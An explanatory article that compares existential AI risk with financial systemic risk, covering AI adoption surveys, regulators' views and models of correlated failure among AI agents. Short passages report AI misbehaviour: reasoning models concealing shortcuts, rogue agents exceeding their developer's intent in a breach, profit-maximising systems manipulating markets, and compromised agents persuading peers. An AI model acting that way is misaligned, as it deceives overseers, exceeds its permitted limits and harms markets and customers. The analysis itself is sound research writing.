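# Existential Risk from AI and the Growth of AI in Finance

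## What are existential risk and systemic risk, and where is AI used in finance?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically diminish humanity's future. Systemic risk, a narrower idea from finance, is the possibility that trouble at some banks or in some markets spreads through the financial system and seriously damages the wider economy. As banks, insurers and investors have adopted AI, some writers have begun to raise the two concerns together. The two risks involve very different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

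### The definitions

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described it as a threat whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation that the survivors could never reverse, and a dystopia from which nobody could ever escape. In the usual AI example, AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend (researchers call this misalignment) and gain control over governments and industry that people never get back. This need not begin with mass death. Nobody has observed such an event, so estimates of its likelihood rely on theory and on experiments with current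 systems.

A catastrophic risk differs from an existential risk in that humanity could recover from it. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, but it counts as catastrophic rather than existential because the population recovered after roughly two centuries.

The 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. The real economy is the part that produces goods and services. The standard example of systemic risk is the global financial crisis of 2007–09. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. Output took roughly four years from the start of the downturn to pass its old peak, and unemployment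 did not fall back to 5% until 2015.

Systemic and catastrophic risk can overlap when losses are measured in money. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that a $10 trillion loss would make an event a global catastrophe, and some estimates of the output lost to the 2007–09 crisis exceed that. Lost output alone, however large, would not make a financial crisis existential, because a crisis is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it.

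In the EU's AI Act of 2024, "systemic risk" means the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models could do to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Central banks and financial regulators generally still use the term in its financial sense.

### How a bank fails

Banks are leveraged, meaning they fund themselves mostly with borrowed money. If a bank holds £100 of loans and bonds and owes £95 to depositors and other creditors, its own capital is £5, and a 5% fall in the value of its assets wipes that out. Its loans run for years and are illiquid, meaning hard to sell quickly, whereas many depositors can ask for their money today. Once enough depositors expect the others to withdraw, each has a good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank's loans are sound, and the result is a run. The bank then has to sell assets in a hurry. This fire sale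 pushes prices down, which reduces the capital of the seller and of every other institution that holds similar assets, and some of those may have to sell in turn. Deposit insurance and emergency lending by central banks are meant to stop this sequence. When they fail, households and companies that never dealt with the bank lose access to credit.

Firms that take no deposits can start a similar spiral. In early 2026, after war broke out between Iran on one side and Israel and the United States on the other, some hedge funds rushed to close bond trades that many of them shared. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), hedge funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, which amplified the fall in bond prices, though the market absorbed the selling. The Committee, whose job is to find and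 reduce threats to UK financial stability, did not attribute any of this to AI.

It does show why a regulator cannot rely on checking firms one by one, since each fund may have been prudent to sell. The Committee made the general point a year earlier in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), its first long treatment of AI, that firms' collective behaviour can endanger the system even where supervisors manage the risks at each firm well. Most arguments about AI and systemic risk are versions of this one.

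### Four kinds of AI in finance

Predictive models have the least autonomy. A credit model estimates an applicant's chance of default from information such as income, debts and payment history. Some lenders use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the answers of many small trees of yes-or-no questions. The software fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. In April 2025 the Bank of England reported that some firms used AI at several points in lending, from screening applicants to setting money aside for expected losses, although AI in credit risk management as a whole was "still in its infancy". Insurers already used AI-based models widely in pricing and underwriting.

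The firm sets cut-offs on the score to determine which decisions such a model can make alone. A lender can use the score to decide small loans automatically and send borderline cases to staff. Fraud models tend to get more freedom because a suspicious card payment has to be stopped in a fraction of a second, but they can only block the payment or let it through.

Trading algorithms place, change and cancel orders too fast for a person to approve each one. The firm chooses the strategy beforehand and sets limits on prices, position sizes and losses, and the algorithm trades alone within those limits. The Committee found that firms trading this way in highly liquid markets were already using established AI techniques in 2025 to improve the forecasts behind their strategies. Autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed. The Committee also cited an International Monetary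 Fund finding that over half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, though patents show interest and are only weak evidence of what a firm uses to trade.

Language-model assistants are hard to rank by autonomy. Formally, they make no decisions, since staff ask them to write code, search documents or draft text and then choose what to do with the answer. An assistant therefore has less power to act than a trading algorithm, but its output is much more open-ended, and a busy employee may pass it on unread. Firms also often have limited insight into these assistants, because outside companies train many of the models and supply them over the cloud. Around half of the firms that answered the Bank's 2024 survey reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used.

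AI agents can act on their own, as trading algorithms do, and handle open-ended tasks, as language models do. The Bank of England defines agentic AI as systems that can take autonomous action towards specified goals by using tools, learning from feedback and adapting to a changing environment. In practice, an agent is usually a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal, plans a step, calls a tool such as a database or a payment system, reads the result and plans the next step. Its permissions determine what it may decide alone. One bank might let an agent recommend a refund for a clerk to approve, while another might let it pay refunds up to a fixed sum without approval. With broad enough permissions, an agent would choose how and when to act, and nobody would see its individual decisions until afterwards.

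Human approval is the usual safeguard, and it may not scale. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum of firms, academics and technology companies that the UK authorities convene, discussed this in February 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their view that keeping a "human in the loop" could come under strain as firms adopt agents and move them from the back office to work that faces the market. (The members spoke for themselves, not for the Bank.)

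### How widely firms use AI

The best recent figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, have run four surveys. The newest is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Firms had until 31 July 2026 to respond, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and the authorities published the results on 26 October.

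Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a digest of UK regulatory news, reports that 86% of 196 respondents used AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. AI use has almost certainly grown, but the size of the latest rise is uncertain because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between 2024 and 2026. The results also describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full survey.

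The share of firms that use AI counts a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm with hundreds of models. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, so a few institutions hold much of the AI that matters for financial stability. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of reported uses. The two measures differ, but there is little doubt that generative AI's share has grown. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with around 31% of deployments.

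Financial firms have adopted AI agents quickly but given them tight permissions. Legal 500 reports that about 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) instead ties the 80% to decision-support agents alone. It also reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These groups must overlap, as one firm can run several kinds of agent. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also reported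 that the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution remained limited.

Figures from elsewhere vary widely. A Hong Kong study based on a survey and interviews between January and July 2026 found that 13% of financial institutions used agents and another 56% planned to, as reported in HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90% 金融學院：監管培訓為關鍵*. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Some of the gap between these findings and a British figure of 2% is probably due to the word "autonomy", which could cover any agent that acts at all or only one that acts without limits. The percentage of firms "using agents" is hard to interpret without knowing what those agents are allowed to do.

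### The Bank of England's judgement on deployment

In March, before the 2026 survey came out, the Financial Policy Committee examined four channels by which AI could threaten financial stability: the core decisions of banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, dependence on outside AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. For each, it considered how large the risk was, how it was likely to change, and whether the authorities had the data to monitor it. According to the Bank of England's record of the meeting, the Committee concluded that there was "little evidence" that the financial system had adopted more advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk.

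"More advanced" AI here includes complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, but not the decision trees that insurers and lenders have used for years. The Committee saw little sign that firms relied on these advanced kinds for credit and insurance underwriting or for core trading and investment. It thought a key reason was that firms could not interpret or predict these systems well enough for the gains to outweigh the risks.

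The Committee did not expect that caution to last. It thought the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as the technology improved and firms reassessed the costs and benefits of using it. It also argued that firms left to decide for themselves could deploy more agents than is good for the financial system. This is because a bank bears its own losses if its payment agent fails, but others bear part of the cost if such agents increase fraud across the payment system, or if trading agents make markets more prone to sharp movements. The Committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and financial markets in particular.

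The Committee's judgement on deployment seems not to have changed by late November 2026, when, according to Business Quarter, it still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. Its concern about AI had grown, however, mostly because of threats from outside banks. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Committee wrote that more sophisticated agents and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Banks can only partly protect themselves by being cautious with AI, since an attacker with a capable agent can target a bank that uses none. The Committee also pointed to recent incidents that illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents. It used these terms, which come from AI safety research, to discuss the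 stability of the financial system, though many people in that field use them with extinction in mind.

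## How did the two worries come to be raised together?

Writers on AI and extinction were taking examples from finance more than a decade before the Bank of England wrote about aligning agents. Economists later borrowed ideas from the writing on AI and extinction. This exchange produced three different links between the two worries, which people often treat as one.

The two worries can be linked by analogy, by a pathway or by a common cause. In the analogy, a market crash is a small model of losing control of machines, and the comparison can be instructive even if no crash ever threatens anybody's survival. In a pathway, a financial collapse, or control over financial systems, helps to bring about a much worse catastrophe. Anyone who claims this needs evidence for every step between the crash and a loss that humanity cannot reverse. With a common cause, the same models, companies or technical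 failings give rise to both dangers, but either could happen without the other.

### The Flash Crash as an analogy

Bostrom drew the analogy in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines far more intelligent than people. A box in the first chapter describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated selling briefly took about a trillion dollars off US share prices. He took three lessons from it. First, simple programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Second, a program keeps following its instructions after the assumption behind them has failed. In 2010 a fund's selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more, and sold faster while other programs passed the same contracts around. Third, events moved too fast for human supervisors, and an automatic halt, installed in advance, stopped the fall.

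Bostrom called the story of the crash a "digression", since the programs were not especially intelligent and the threat from them was "fundamentally different" from the one his book is about. Prices also recovered most of their losses soon after the halt, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. The crash is therefore a fair illustration of how instructions go wrong, but poor evidence about irreversible harm.

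Others used the crash differently. OODA Loop's commentary *Artificial intelligence isn't a threat yet* (2015) cited flash crashes to turn attention from superintelligence to ordinary faulty software, arguing that a machine need not be superintelligent to do a lot of damage if people give it enough power. By contrast, Grossi (2016), in a blog post also called *Superintelligence*, told readers to replace the Terminator with the Flash Crash as their metaphor for the dangers of AI. His list of lessons leaves out the automatic halt, the one part of the story in which automation helped. He also briefly suggested, without argument, a pathway in which a superintelligent machine might crash the economy to distract the people who could switch it off.

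The comparison continued in 2025, when IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* discussed the crash alongside research from the AI company Anthropic. In that research, reasoning models often failed to disclose that they had used outside help or taken shortcuts. The article mentions alignment research, but the disruption it describes is in markets.

### Gensler's warnings and the extinction statement

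Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his research assistant, Lily Bailey, started from finance. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), they argued that as firms everywhere adopted deep learning, the financial system could become more uniform and more interconnected, with gaps in its regulation.

They set out five routes to trouble, which Vereckey summarises in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*:

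- Firms train their models on the same few datasets, so the models make similar predictions and the firms herd.
- The design of deep learning models makes them more sensitive and could make rare, extreme events more common. Firms may also come to depend on a few models as they depended on three credit-rating agencies before 2008.
- Lightly regulated start-ups adopt the technology faster than banks do, and business moves to where supervision is weakest.
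- Models at different firms coordinate with one another, and regulators may recognise it only afterwards.
- Chatbots give customers standardised advice, which sends many of them into or out of the same assets together.

Each route leads to a fragile financial system and a damaged economy. Gensler continued to make this argument as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. OODA Loop's *Is deep learning the future of financial stability or volatility and crisis* (2023) quotes his warning that "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" might lie hidden in predictive data analytics. According to Vereckey, he gave the years as 2032 or 2028 in an interview with Bloomberg, so he is unlikely to have meant any of them as a forecast. He worried that many firms would rely on a handful of foundation models and respond to events in the same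 way. The rules that the SEC proposed that summer instead addressed the conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive analytics on their own customers.

The worry about extinction reached a wide public in the same year. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that scientists should concentrate on harms already known.

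The sentence does not mention finance, so it cannot count as an argument for any of the three links. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also separates "immediate" risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, from the possibility of future systems threatening human existence. The statement matters to this history mainly because the people who signed its warning about extinction included executives whose companies' models would later worry bank supervisors.

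### Misalignment enters financial economics

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada connected the two worries more deliberately in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). The paper first appeared in September 2023, and they revised it in June 2024. In the revised version, they state that their work builds on AI safety research, including a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that came out in October 2023, after the first version.

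The authors could borrow from AI safety because economists already had a suitable theory, the principal–agent problem. In this problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully observe. Financial supervisors are principals in this sense, and banks are their agents. Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI as an agent that rationally maximises whatever objective it has, which adds a second layer in which the bank is the principal and the AI is its agent. The AI's objective works like a contract and is always incomplete, because nobody can write down every circumstance in advance.

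Their example is EURISKO, a program that won a naval wargame in the early 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the fleet could keep manoeuvring. A human admiral would not need to be told not to do this. Similarly, a trading system instructed only to maximise profit might manipulate the market without being asked to. Bostrom's selling program failed for a similar reason. This is the best support for the common-cause argument, because incomplete instructions could cause trouble in a market today and, in theory, much greater trouble with a far more capable system.

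But Danielsson and Uthemann use "misalignment" more broadly than AI safety researchers usually do, to include conflict with the aims of the financial authorities as well as those of the AI's owner. They write that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining one. On that day an AI that sells everything may be doing what its owner wants, and the damage comes from many institutions selling at once. This is an old incentive problem, and it would remain even if every AI were perfectly aligned with its owner. Evidence of this sort of misalignment is little help in judging whether developers could lose control of an advanced system.

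Misalignment is one of four channels of harm in the paper. The first is malicious use. The paper predicts that most of this will come from employees who stay just within the law while using AI to find profitable loopholes, but that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will use AI too. Another channel is misinformed use and overreliance. Managers come to trust an AI on simple, repetitive tasks and then give it harder ones, and it offers confident advice about situations for which it has almost no data. The last is market structure. Building the best systems takes scarce data, staff and computing power, so a few suppliers dominate and their customers see risk in the same way. If a supervisor buys from the same supplier as the banks, it may miss the same mistakes they do.

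The paper comes closest to the existential worry when it discusses dependence. The authors argue that officials who grow used to good advice from AI may be unable to do without it, and that switching the AI off may become impossible because it performs vital functions. The authors doubt that restricting AI to advice would help, since a system can present officials with one sensible option and one disastrous one. They also doubt that a trading halt, which worked in 2010, would stop a complex strategy spread across several markets. Even so, the authorities in this account lose control only of the financial system. The authors call artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can) "purely theoretical".

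Danielsson and Uthemann also propose six criteria for deciding which of a financial authority's own tasks suit AI. The table gives the question behind each criterion and their ratings for three tasks.

| Criterion | Question | Fraud and compliance | Failure of a large bank | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Rare | Very rare or unavailable |
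| Mutability | How much do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Fully | Fully |
| Objectives | Can officials give the AI clear goals? | Clear | Complex | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Who would have to take the decision? | One body | Several bodies | Several bodies, across countries |
| Responsibility | Is it clear who answers for damage? | Mostly clear | Often unclear | Unclear even afterwards |
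| Consequences | How bad are mistakes? | Small | Severe | Very severe |

AI is much better suited to routine supervision of single firms than to macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last, so a model has little to learn from. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not results from tests of any AI system. Even the most severe costs they consider are economic, running to several trillion dollars.

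Early press coverage kept to this financial meaning. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) discussed the paper alongside a Bank of England staff post on opaque trading models and a speech by Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, both about financial stability.

### Existential warnings in the banking news

By late 2026 the two worries were appearing in the same news stories. On 13 October Reuters reported that bank supervisors were increasing their scrutiny of AI, in a story Khaleej Times published as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In one sentence, it reports that Anthropic researchers have warned that powerful AI could escape human control and even pose an existential threat. The story's argument is only about the financial worry, and it does not explain what the warning has to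 do with banks or say that the supervisors see a connection.

The story's details offer some support for a common cause. The security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used Anthropic's Claude Code, together with a Chinese-developed agent, to hack South Korean banks. The story also says that rogue OpenAI agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the South Korean case a person apparently directed the tools, so it is evidence of misuse. The Hugging Face breach bears more directly on the existential worry, because the agents themselves went beyond what their developer intended. But it was a limited incident, and it is weak evidence of whether a much more capable system could permanently escape control.

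### What the Federal Reserve's contacts meant

In a survey published a month later, 87% of the contacts questioned for the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of 13 November named AI as a salient risk to the financial system (Schroeder 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The share was 50% in the spring and 30% in autumn 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI's Impact on Financial Stability*. These figures measure concern about the financial system, though they can look like evidence that financiers now share the existential worry.

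Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gather these views as part of their market intelligence, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The sample is tiny. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the number of respondents as 23, so 87% is 20 people. The autumn 2025 survey also had 23 contacts, so its 30% is about seven. The increase is still large, but it shows only how many in a small group of market professionals named AI, not how likely or severe they thought the danger was.

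Schroeder lists the respondents' concerns as cyberattacks, complex ways of financing AI, and a slowdown in AI earnings that sets off a broad fall in markets. The financing and earnings worries are about money invested in the AI industry, and neither requires an AI system to malfunction. A year earlier, the new concern was that investors' enthusiasm for AI might fade and bring down share prices, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). Fear of cyberattacks has since grown. Mint reports that 43% of respondents named them as a separate risk, up from 20% in the spring. None of the reported answers concerns human extinction.

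Officials have gone further than these contacts in discussing how AI itself might misbehave. On 16 November Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned of herding, market manipulation by self-learning algorithms, and customers' AI agents speeding up bank runs. He also said rogue AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the financial system, CNA reports. In Britain, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee has spoken of trading agents whose incentives become "misaligned" with those of regulators and the public good, according to the news site FIN. He uses the word in the same broad sense as Danielsson and Uthemann.

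All these cases, like the Bank of England's November report, concern harm to markets, banks or the wider economy, not existential risk. That is weak evidence of what officials privately think about extinction, because they are legally responsible for the financial system and would have little reason to discuss extinction in a report on financial stability.

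## Could many AI systems make the same mistake at once?

They could, and testing any one system would probably not reveal the risk. Gensler's warning about firms that train on the same datasets depends on how closely the firms' errors match (the correlation of their errors). Shared errors add up across a market, while errors that differ from firm to firm tend to cancel out.

### How separate firms come to share errors

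Suppose 100 banks each use a model to estimate how far house prices could fall, and lend accordingly. If the models' errors are unrelated, some banks lend too much and others too little, and total lending ends up about right. But if all 100 banks train their models on the same twenty years of prices, and those years contain no national slump, they will all lend too much and all lose money when a national slump comes.

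Shared data can lead banks' AI systems to make the same mistake even when every bank builds its own model. Firms that adapt the same foundation model share data and also inherit any mistakes its developer made. A shared supplier can cause failures that have little to do with accuracy. If the supplier's service goes down, or it sends out a faulty update, all its customers are affected at once.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

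Suppose N systems each make errors with variance s², where variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two systems, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of s², one for each system, and N(N−1) terms of r·s², one for each system paired with each of the others. Taking the average instead of the sum divides the variance by N², which gives:

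variance of the average error = s²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The table gives the variance of the average error as a multiple of s². With 100 systems, the variance is 0.01s² at r = 0 and 0.307s² at r = 0.3, about 31 times as much. As the number of systems, N, grows, the variance approaches r·s² and never drops below it.

| Number of systems | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.40 | r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
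| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The last two columns use correlations from a forecasting experiment with language models, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). On 50 questions, errors correlated at about 0.68 between agents running on the same model and about 0.40 between agents from different model families. Ten agents on one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten from different families about 2.2. A market of ten agents on one model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error is too wide to conclude that the market was worse, but there is no sign that pooling the forecasts helped. Correlations among credit or trading models could be quite different.

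A supervisor who tests one bank's model can measure s², the variance of its errors, but measuring r, the correlation between firms' errors, requires comparing firms. A change that improves every firm's results can make the whole system worse. If 100 firms replaced their unrelated models with a single shared one, they might halve each firm's error variance but give their errors a correlation of 0.9. Each firm's own tests would show an improvement, but the variance of the average error would rise 45-fold, from 0.01 to 0.45 times the original s². Kleinberg and Raghavan made a general version of this argument in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, adopting the same algorithm can leave everyone worse off overall even if it beats every alternative each firm has.

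Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. This is compatible with the forecasting result, because different models can become more alike as they improve and still be less alike than copies of one model. If the same pattern held in real markets, r would tend to rise with each generation of models. But the evidence comes entirely from simulations, and the experiments did not test the effect of adding more agents.

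### What the Federal Reserve monograph proves

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents the most detailed theory of shared failure among AI agents. The paper, by two Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, studies a "fleet" of agents that belong to many firms but may run on one foundation model.

The paper's first result is a floor under the fleet's average loss per agent in bad cases. Each agent has ordinary losses of its own, and occasionally a common shock, such as a bad model update, hits them all. The paper measures risk by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In its example, the shock has a 3% chance of happening and makes each agent lose 1 unit, and ordinary losses average 0.15. In a large fleet, the ordinary losses even out at 0.15. But the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of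 cases, so expected shortfall settles at 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 however many agents join. Without the shock, it would fall to 0.15. The general formula for the floor is Mp/(1 − τ) + μ, where M is the size of the shock, p its probability, 1 − τ the share of cases counted as worst, and μ the average ordinary loss. This floor is the counterpart of the r·s² limit for rare, large losses.

The second result concerns contagion, where a fault starts at one agent and spreads along links such as shared passwords or tools. If an agent has c links on average and each passes the fault on with probability q, the agent infects an average of β = cq others. The outbreak dies out if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 it can reach a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). This share is about 80% when β = 2. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about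 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who gets into all four groups can still reach about 80%.

Agents can also infect one another by persuasion, when a compromised agent sends a plausible request and the recipient carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. A fleet with β = 0.8 on its technical links looks safe, but if messages between agents contribute another 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An audit of only passwords and networks would miss the risk from messages. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to act can then spread the fault by both routes.

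The third result models cascades over time as a Hawkes process, in which each harmful event temporarily raises the chance of further events at other agents, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. If each event triggers η others on average, the long-run rate of harmful events is the baseline rate (the rate without triggering) divided by 1 − η. This is twice the baseline at η = 0.5 and ten times the baseline at η = 0.9. At η = 1 or above, no stable rate exists.

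Isolation works better against cascades than against contagion in these models, because splitting the fleet into m groups divides η by m. The difference comes from the modeling assumptions. In the contagion model, agents keep the same number of links but have them all within their own group, so an outbreak still reaches 80% of that group. In the cascade model, they lose their outside links without replacing them. Whether isolation would help as much in practice probably depends on whether firms replace the links they cut.

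Nagaraj and Lee also prove that reviewing agents' actions cannot lower the floor for irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall. This follows almost directly from their assumption that review comes after the act. In their model, the floor falls only if the agents lose the dangerous power or fewer of them are exposed to the common shock. The irreversible harms here are ones like a lost payment, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an existential catastrophe.

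AI agents can share a risk even when each runs on a different model. Suppose an agent's loss includes 10% of its peers' average loss in calm conditions and 60% under stress, because agents copy one another more when conditions are bad. Expected shortfall is then 0.292, compared with an average loss of 0.173. Splitting the agents into 16 groups that each face separate conditions would remove about four-fifths of this gap, but a market-wide panic would hit all the groups together. Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents do copy one another more under stress, so this assumption remains a conjecture.

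The remedies differ by source of danger.

| Source of danger | What reduces it | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| A shock to a shared model | Fewer agents on the same model; staged updates; no power to take irreversible actions | More agents on that model; review after an irreversible action |
| Faults that spread through shared systems | Separate passwords and tools; models different enough that one attack does not work on all | Isolated groups, if an attacker enters all of them |
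| Persuasion between agents | Limits on which agents can exchange messages; checks on who issued an instruction | Separating technical networks alone |
| More copying under stress | Designs that keep agents from copying more in a crisis; groups that face separate conditions | Using different models |

These results are theorems, not empirical findings. The monograph's simulations use illustrative numbers to check that the formulas are right. Estimating the real values would be hard because the financial system may have had only one fleet-wide event, or none, and because a common shock, contagion and mutual copying can look the same in aggregate data. The monograph is therefore much more useful for choosing among remedies than for judging how large the danger is.

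### Do language models herd?

Experiments can measure some of what the monograph assumes. Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, was already warning of herding in February 2025, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Later that year a Federal Reserve study subtitled "Taming the Animal Spirits" found the opposite tendency. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models herded less than human professionals. (Lee is also a co-author of the monograph.)

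Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009. An asset priced at 50 may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The fuller results they presented under the same title (Hansen and Lee, 2026) average the answers of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. Each version of the experiment had four sessions of eight rounds.

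In the first version, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed. The price already reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders never profit from ignoring their own signals. In the second, the value changes only 15% of the time. Traders who receive a signal know that the value has changed, but the market maker who sets the price does not, so the price moves too slowly and following earlier traders can be profitable. The researchers also ran the second version with extra instructions on how to maximise profit. The table shows the main types of decision as shares of the total.

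| Decision | Humans, first version | AI, first version | Humans, second version | AI, second version | AI told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the market whatever the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Went against the market whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

The 97.4% is less reassuring than it looks. In one round of the second version, four of the six earlier decisions were purchases and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad signal. With the information in the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying was right either way. Three of the four models followed their own signal in every decision in this version.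 They avoided herding largely because they ignored the trading history in their reasoning, a mistake they shared.

Hansen and Lee also define herding more narrowly than regulators usually do, counting only traders who ignore their private information and imitate the market. Regulators worry about many firms making the same trade for any reason, including because their models process the same news and produce the same output. The experiment gives each trader a separate signal, so it cannot rule out this broader kind of herding, and Hansen and Lee leave the problem of firms sharing models to other research.

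Telling the agents to maximise profit made a large difference. They followed the market in about 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would have good reason to give the same instruction. The evidence is less clear on how readily these agents herd. In the 2026 results, herding was the best choice in about 82% of their decisions, so they took more than half of their chances to herd, but the monograph describes them as leaving most of those chances unused.

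Another variation shows how training can produce shared errors. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions. When the researchers swapped the colours without changing the probabilities, the share fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of all decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news. The models probably learned the colours' usual meanings from human writing, and any model trained on similar text could do the same.

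These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones had replaced them by late 2026. Newer work is less encouraging about diversity. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ballestero and colleagues (2026) had language models play coordination games, and their choices stayed just as similar when the payoffs rewarded being different. Human players in the same position varied their choices more. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds the measured decisions of language-model traders into a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes for their correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also reports that none of the academic trading designs it rated implements the controls that market rules require.

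### Dependence on a few suppliers

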